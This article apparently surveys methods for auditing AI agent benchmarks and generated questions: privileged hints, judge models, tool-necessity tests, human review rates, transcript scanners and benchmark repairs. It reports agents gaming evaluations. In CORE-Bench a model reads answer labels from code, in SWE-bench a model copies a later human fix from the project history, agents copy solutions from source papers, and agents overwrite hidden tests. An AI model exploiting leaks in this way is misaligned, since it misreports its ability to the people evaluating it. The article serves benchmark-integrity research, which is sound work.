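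A search that finds no rival answer may have missed one. Chen and colleagues claim uniqueness only among the candidates they inspected, and they don't pass a question while a plausible candidate remains unresolved. Similarly, auditors in *CMASS* may exclude a candidate only by citing a fact that shows it fails one of the question's conditions, because a lack of evidence for a candidate doesn't rule it out. A closed database allows a stronger conclusion. A program could compare every March payment in the furniture maker's accounts and prove that only Corrie Brassware was paid twice for one invoice without a refund.

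### Judging from the solver's side

*AutoSciBench* checks whether the question and data files visible to the solver imply one answer. Its tasks come from fields such as computational biology, and many involve an analysis that the question deliberately doesn't explain. After a solver makes three attempts, a judge model reads the records of all three and decides whether the visible material supports one method as the most accurate and whether that method leads to exactly one answer.

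The judge also sees the answer key and the generator's notes. Its instructions allow it to use the notes to understand what the question asks for, but not as evidence that the solver could have worked out the answer.

This distinction helps catch a fault that can go unnoticed when a solver succeeds with a hint. The request "Which supplier did we pay twice in March?" appeared sound when a hint pointed the solver to payments 7102 and 7388. A judge who follows the AutoSciBench rule has to ignore those payment numbers and work out the answer from the request and the accounts. Three suppliers fit, so the request fails. The same reasoning would expose a task whose reference solution contains a record number that the agent has no way to find.

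The AutoSciBench judge must also decide whether a wrong answer reflects a legitimate reading of the task or a mistake. In one task, the solver estimates how many DNA molecules were in a sample by counting short tags, one for each original molecule. The generator made the task harder by adding reading errors, which make copies of one tag look like different tags. In all three attempts, the solver counted the altered tags as separate molecules. EvoBrowseComp's rule could have removed the question because the attempts agreed on a wrong answer. But counting the altered tags separately is a mistake, because the task is to estimate the number of original molecules.

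This is a better way to treat difficult questions, but it relies heavily on the judge. The pipeline aims for tasks on which every attempt fails, so when a task meets this goal, no attempt at that stage shows that the task is discoverable. The same model also serves as generator, solver and judge within each run, so if it misunderstands the science when it writes the key, it may repeat the mistake when it judges the task. The judge may also fail to ignore the notes it is given, just as the models trained by Penaloza and colleagues failed to keep their hints secret.

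Results from newer models provide some of the missing evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 78.9% on the tasks it had generated, and the newer GPT-6 Astra averaged 94.0% on the same tasks. On the tasks Claude Opus 4.8 had generated, Opus 4.8 itself averaged 62.3% and Claude Opus 5 averaged 81.8%. So most of the tasks are discoverable, including many that the model that generated them could not solve reliably. The few that even the newest models fail are worth inspecting for faults.

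Separate ratings by Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol are less helpful. The two models scored from 1 to 5 how clearly a question and its files lead to one checkable answer.

| Field | Human-made tasks | Tasks by Claude Opus 4.8 | Tasks by GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational biology | 2.43 | 3.08 | 4.08 |
| Materials science | 4.76 | 3.49 | 3.93 |
| Clinical imaging | 2.38 | 2.99 | 3.60 |

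The generated materials science tasks scored lower than the human-made ones on this measure, despite their higher overall ratings. The ratings may also be a poor guide to whether a task has one answer. The human-made biology tasks scored only 2.43, yet GPT-6 Astra got 98% of them right, which would be nearly impossible if many lacked a single answer. The judges may have marked them down because some depend on outside databases as well as the provided files.

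### Why a tool call does not prove that the tool was needed

Some pipelines treat the use of tools as a sign that a question requires them. Wang and colleagues, for example, accept a task only if a successful agent used web pages, services and the command line. Such a rule can show that the agent used each tool, but not that it would have failed without one of them.

*With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) tested this with two agents that can use tools to work on images, on problems such as reading text and charts. For each problem an agent solved with tools, the paper checked whether a version without tools, or a text-only model trained on similar material, could solve it too. At least one of these alternatives solved 93.2% of the problems that DeepEyesV2 had solved and 96.0% of those that Thyme had solved. Many of the tool calls only confirmed what the agent had already worked out. Counting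 a problem if either alternative solved it makes the overlap somewhat generous, but a record full of tool calls would still have been very misleading about what the tools contributed. Similarly, GPT-5's scores on SciAgentBench fell by less than a quarter without tools.

Search agents can use the web to check their memory. *LiveBrowseComp* reports that more than half of agents' search queries on BrowseComp tested the agents' own guesses rather than following leads from earlier results. When the researchers removed the pages that supported the answer, agents with search tools did worse than models without them. A plausible explanation is that the agents dropped correct guesses they couldn't confirm. If so, their usual scores depend on having pages that confirm their guesses, but not on discovering the answers there.

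Counting tool calls doesn't reliably show whether a question needs its tools. Pang and colleagues label a correctly solved question easy if the solver needed few rounds of tool calls, and hard if it needed many. A short run is a useful warning of a shortcut, and the pipeline uses short runs to find clues to weaken. But a long run may come from a cautious agent that repeatedly checks an answer it remembered. *FORT-Searcher* (2026), another source of training questions, adds an "answer-before-evidence" indicator, which flags runs where the agent reaches the answer before finding support for it.

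A better way to test whether a question needs tools is to run the same model on it with and without them. *SearchArt* comes close, since its baseline model has to fail every attempt without tools before it tries with them. As with hints, though, a few attempts are weak evidence about any one question. Suppose tools make no difference and the model has a 20% chance of success on each attempt. There is still a 24% chance that it fails all four attempts without tools and then succeeds at least once in four attempts with them.

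### How many faulty questions get through

A few projects had people review samples of questions that had passed the automatic checks.

| Source | Purpose | Questions reviewed | Share that passed | What the reviewers looked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Demystifying Deep Search* | Test | About 450 | 44% | Every fact needed, sound logic, no hints |
| *REDSearcher* | Training | 500 | Over 85% | Consistent logic, enough evidence |
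| *EvoBrowseComp* | Test | 400 | 90.8% | Agreement with the evidence, no ambiguity |
| *QUEST* (2026) | Training | 200 | 99% | Clear, solvable, faithful to the scoring guide |

These figures can't be used to rank the pipelines, because the reviewers applied different standards at different stages. Song and colleagues, for example, rejected some questions that had a correct answer but contained a hint. The questions in *QUEST*, which trains research agents, had already been through a filter that kept only successful runs. Its reviewers also compared 110 of the automatic verifiers' decisions with human judgments and found two errors, both wrong answers that a verifier had accepted.

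People failed to solve 53% of REDSearcher's questions within half an hour, and reviewers rejected somewhat less than 15%. If the questions people attempted were similar to those the reviewers checked, and every faulty question went unsolved, faults rather than difficulty could explain up to 28% of the failures.

Most of these reviews probably miss some faults, because the reviewers could see information that a solver lacks. WebDetective's reviewers had the answer and the chain of facts, and EvoBrowseComp's compared each question with its list of evidence. Even in *FORT-Searcher*'s careful audit, the three annotators knew the answers, although they received the questions in random order and did not know which ones the pipeline had revised. Reviewers with such information can easily confirm that the key is right, but they are less likely to think of a rival answer. Chen and colleagues require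 their agent to look for a rival answer before it sees the key, but none of the four reviews in the table required this of its reviewers.

The remaining faults matter most at the top of a ranking. If 9.2% of a test's questions are ambiguous or contradict their evidence, as in the EvoBrowseComp sample, a perfect agent could score from about 91% to 100%, depending on how often it matched the answer keys to those questions by chance. A three-point gap between two agents that both score around 90% could then come entirely from the faulty questions.

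## Audits of what agents did on finished tests

Once agents have taken a test, its makers can read the record of each run, which usually contains the request, the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results. In the furniture maker's accounts, two agents can both earn the point for answering "Corrie Brassware", one by opening six payments and the other by reading the answer in a file that someone left in the environment. A third agent may score zero because the payment tool crashed. Unlike the scores, the records often let the makers tell ability apart from luck, leaks and broken tools.

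### Valid tasks and valid verdicts

Zhu and colleagues drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has 43 checks for agent tests and treats the validity of tasks and verdicts separately. A task is valid if agents with the tested ability, and no others, can complete it. A verdict is valid if the verifier passes the agent exactly when the agent has completed the task.

By this standard, the question about the brass hinges is an invalid task with a valid verdict. A valid task can also get an invalid verdict. If the verifier accepted any reply containing the right name, for example, an agent could pass by listing all 140 suppliers.

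Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten widely used tests. Seven had invalid tasks, seven had invalid verdicts, and all ten had gaps in how they reported their results. The researchers then measured how much some of the flaws changed scores.

| Test | Flaw | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Some requests are impossible, and doing nothing counts as a correct refusal | An agent that sends empty replies passes 38% |
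| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the hidden tests | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench | The tests vary the numbers in the data but not its shape or memory layout | Scores about 31 points too high |
| WebArena | The verifier ignores extra text and accepts some empty replies | Scores 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed after release and broke 13 of 46 tasks | One agent's score 28 points too low |

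On τ-bench, the agent that did nothing beat one based on GPT-4o.

A careful reader can find many such flaws in a test's files but can miss others. SWE-bench Verified received full marks in the checklist's assessment for keeping the answers away from agents and for having no exploitable weaknesses, but records of later runs showed an agent reading the answer.

### Using a model to read the records

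Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, built four "scanners" based on the checklist. Each scanner is a set of instructions for a model that reads one record and looks for one kind of flaw: an exposed answer, a broken tool, an unclear answer format or an answer that is easy to guess. The model also sees the expected answer and the reference solution, if they are available. It has to cite the messages that support its score. For exposed answers, it uses this scale:

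| Score | Evidence in the record |
|---|---|
| 0 | The agent does not appear able to reach the answer |
| 1 | The agent reaches material it may not have been meant to see, but it is unclear whether this helps |
| 2 | The agent can reach or does reach forbidden material, but this is not enough to pass |
| 3 | The agent reaches the answer and passes because of it |

The researchers developed the scanners on runs from SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2.0, CORE-Bench, MLE-Bench and MLRC-Bench. The last three involve research work, and CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce the results of published papers. The researchers then fixed the instructions and tried the scanners on new tasks from SWE-bench Verified and CORE-Bench, and on KernelBench, τ²-Bench and CVE-Bench, which asks agents to exploit known weaknesses in web applications.

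The clearest leaks were in CORE-Bench. One task was to run three programs and report the labels of two lines in the final plot. GPT-5.4 read the labels in the plotting program's code without running any of the programs. The human reviewer gave this a 3. In other CORE-Bench tasks, agents guessed that a paper's result was "<0.05", a common threshold in statistics, or lost the point for answering "light blue" when the answer key had "blue".

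In SWE-bench Verified, some bug reports spelled out the fix. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also searched the project's history of saved changes, which still included changes made after the bug report. It found the human programmer's fix and copied it, including the explanatory comment.

### How far to trust the scanners

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each ran all four scanners, and people checked a sample of the results. A record counts as flawed here if it scores 2 or 3. "Found" is the estimated share of flawed records that a scanner flagged, and "confirmed" is the share of its flags that people agreed with.

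| Flaw | GPT-5.4: found | GPT-5.4: confirmed | Sonnet 4.6: found | Sonnet 4.6: confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed answer | 70% | 39% | 42% | 62% |
| Unclear answer format | 25% | 37% | 45% | 31% |
| Guessable answer | 93% | 62% | 44% | 69% |
| Broken tool | 74% | 16% | 17% | 12% |

A flag is therefore only a reason to read the run's record. False alarms matter even more when leaks are rare. If only 2% of 1,000 runs used an exposed answer, the GPT-5.4 scanner would catch 14 of those 20 runs and wrongly flag about 157 others.

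The agreement may also be inflated, because the reviewers could see the scanner's output while they graded. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, by contrast, engineers formed their own view of each task before reading the automatic analysis.

Many false alarms came from not knowing what a test was for. By design, CORE-Bench leaves out software packages that the agent has to install, and GPT-5.4 often reported this as a broken tool. In a τ²-Bench conversation, a service agent told a simulated customer which order contained a tablet. GPT-5.4 appears to have confused the two speakers. It found that the order number matched the reference solution and gave the exchange a 3, while Sonnet 4.6 and the human reviewer gave it a 0.

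A plain text search does worse. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) describes one that produced 348 hits on seven tasks. People read the hits and found that none was a leak. One of the phrases it searched for was "ground truth", which agents had used for their own test cases.

### Whether a leak changed the score

An agent may not use an answer it has been given. While developing the scanners, Mohl and colleagues put correct solutions into some agents' instructions, but the agents often did the work themselves, and some of them failed.

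Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, therefore check separately whether the test exposed something useful, whether the agent used it, and whether the verifier gave credit for the result. They used a model to judge 2,385 runs from 15 tests. On Frontier Science, a set of research questions, 331 of the 494 passing runs had a misleading score, mostly because the agent had found the source paper and copied its solution. The judge was fairly reliable on this test. In 53 runs that people had labelled, it caught 29 of the 38 cases of copying and wrongly flagged two of the 12 runs in which the agent had worked out the answer.

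This result is a warning for anyone who generates questions from published documents. The document is the generator's privileged hint, but an agent with a search engine may be able to find it too. That is fair if the test is meant to measure search, but it lets the agent skip the reasoning if the test is meant to measure that.

Runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850, and the others averaged 0.403. Shao and colleagues attribute the difference to the leak, but the two sets of runs may have differed in other ways. A rerun with the paper blocked would give a better estimate of the leak's effect.

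They also built an example of a leak that wasn't in a file. A program generated puzzles about which variables cause which, and always listed causes before their effects. A method that used this order scored 0.639, compared with 0.018 without it. The submitted code looked normal, so an auditor would have to know how the generator worked to spot the leak.

### Comparing the hint, the question and the runs

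To audit a question written with a privileged hint, an auditor needs the hint, the request as the agent saw it, and the successful and failed runs. The auditor can start by listing what the hint contains, such as the answer, the record numbers and the steps, and then finding where each item first appears in a run.

If an item first appears in the request, the generator put it there. If it first appears in a tool result, the auditor can check whether the agent was meant to find it with that tool. If the agent writes it without a visible source, the agent may have guessed it, remembered it or received it in a way the record doesn't show.

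The table applies this method to the furniture maker's accounts. The hint consists of the answer ("Corrie Brassware") and the payment numbers 7102 and 7388.

| Request | What the runs show | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions brass hinges | Successful runs search for the product and open no payments | Leakage through the wording |
| Original request | A successful run opens payment 7388 before listing any payments | Leakage through a file or tool |
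| Leaves out the invoice and the refund | Failed runs open all six payments and name Ostler Timber | Ambiguity |
| Original request, but `list_payments` is missing | Failed runs try payment numbers at random | The task is not discoverable |
| Original request | Successful runs open all six payments, while failed runs name Ostler Timber without noticing its refund | Real difficulty |

Ostler Timber is the wrong answer in two of these rows. Choosing it is a mistake on the original request but a reasonable reading of the vague one. The auditor can only tell a mistake from a reasonable reading by comparing the failed runs with the request. Successful runs wouldn't reveal the ambiguity, because an agent that picks Corrie Brassware by luck leaves much the same record as one that picks it for a good reason.

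An auditor needs at least one successful run without the hint to conclude that a question is difficult rather than impossible. Runs with the hint help locate the obstacle. For example, if agents pass once a hint tells them that the refund matters, the auditor can check whether the request already mentions refunds. If it does, the hint was a reminder, and if not, the hint supplied a missing condition.

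The auditor should also look for rival answers before opening the hint, as Chen and colleagues' agent does. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, attribute many defects to "solution fixation", in which people who know a solution assume that their own choices are obvious. One task they found had passed several rounds of expert review, even though it asks for a list of drugs written as SMILES, a text code for molecules, and its verifier looks for the name "Foscarnet".

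An agent's records add something to an audit of the test's files, though perhaps not much if the files are already good. Tu and colleagues' auditing model found 10 of 12 confirmed defects in one science test from the files alone, and 11 when it also had an agent's program and results. On another test, the extra material helped some models but not others.

In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used a more independent standard, the repairs that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had themselves proposed. An auditing agent that read both files and records found 14 of the 21 problems behind those repairs.

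### What test makers have corrected

Zhu and colleagues repaired CVE-Bench. Its verifier had counted one type of attack as successful if the SLEEP command appeared in the database's log, even if it had never run. This had inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points. Agents could also pass by contacting a forbidden server directly instead of making the web application do it. Preventing this lowered success rates by another 10 percentage points.

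The SWE-bench team has patched the leak of later changes, and the version described in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* deletes those changes and blocks network access. According to Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, the same leak affected Multi-SWE-bench and SWE-PolyBench, which were built in the same way. The SWE-PolyBench team had fixed the ready-made environments it publishes, but not the code for building new ones.

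Some tests have too many faults to be worth repairing. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation after a later audit of its own found many broken tasks in that test too.

Newer tests can include an audit from the start. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which follows the checklist, a separate agent computes each score on data that the tested agent can't reach. An auditing agent also inspects every run for attempts to game the score.

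### What an audit can miss

Auditors cannot easily tell from a run's record whether an agent relied on memory. In a CVE-Bench run, Claude Opus 4.6 forged a login with the secret key "Dtale", which it had not looked up. Both scanners and the human reviewer scored this as only a possible violation, partly because using public knowledge may be fair in a hacking test. Shao and colleagues exclude answers recalled without tools from their audit.

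OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each SWE-bench Verified task, for up to 15 turns per task, to find out what they remembered. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the bug report for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID. Such answers show that a model knows a solution, but not whether it used that knowledge in a particular run.

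An audit also covers only the agents that took the test. One Terminal-Bench task requires a program that outputs a single digit, so a program that always prints the same digit has a 10% chance of passing. The scanners detected this because one agent tried it. If every agent had attempted the task honestly, the scanners might have missed the weakness. Mohl and colleagues suggest adding agents that look for shortcuts.

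Finding no flaws in a small sample proves little. If a scanner catches half of all flawed records, its user needs about 120 records with no flaws found to be 95% confident that fewer than 5% are flawed. GPT-5.4 caught 25% of unclear answer formats, and at that rate the user would need about 240. These numbers assume that the records are independent. Ten runs on one question share the same wording, tools and answer key, so they provide much less evidence than one run on each of ten questions.
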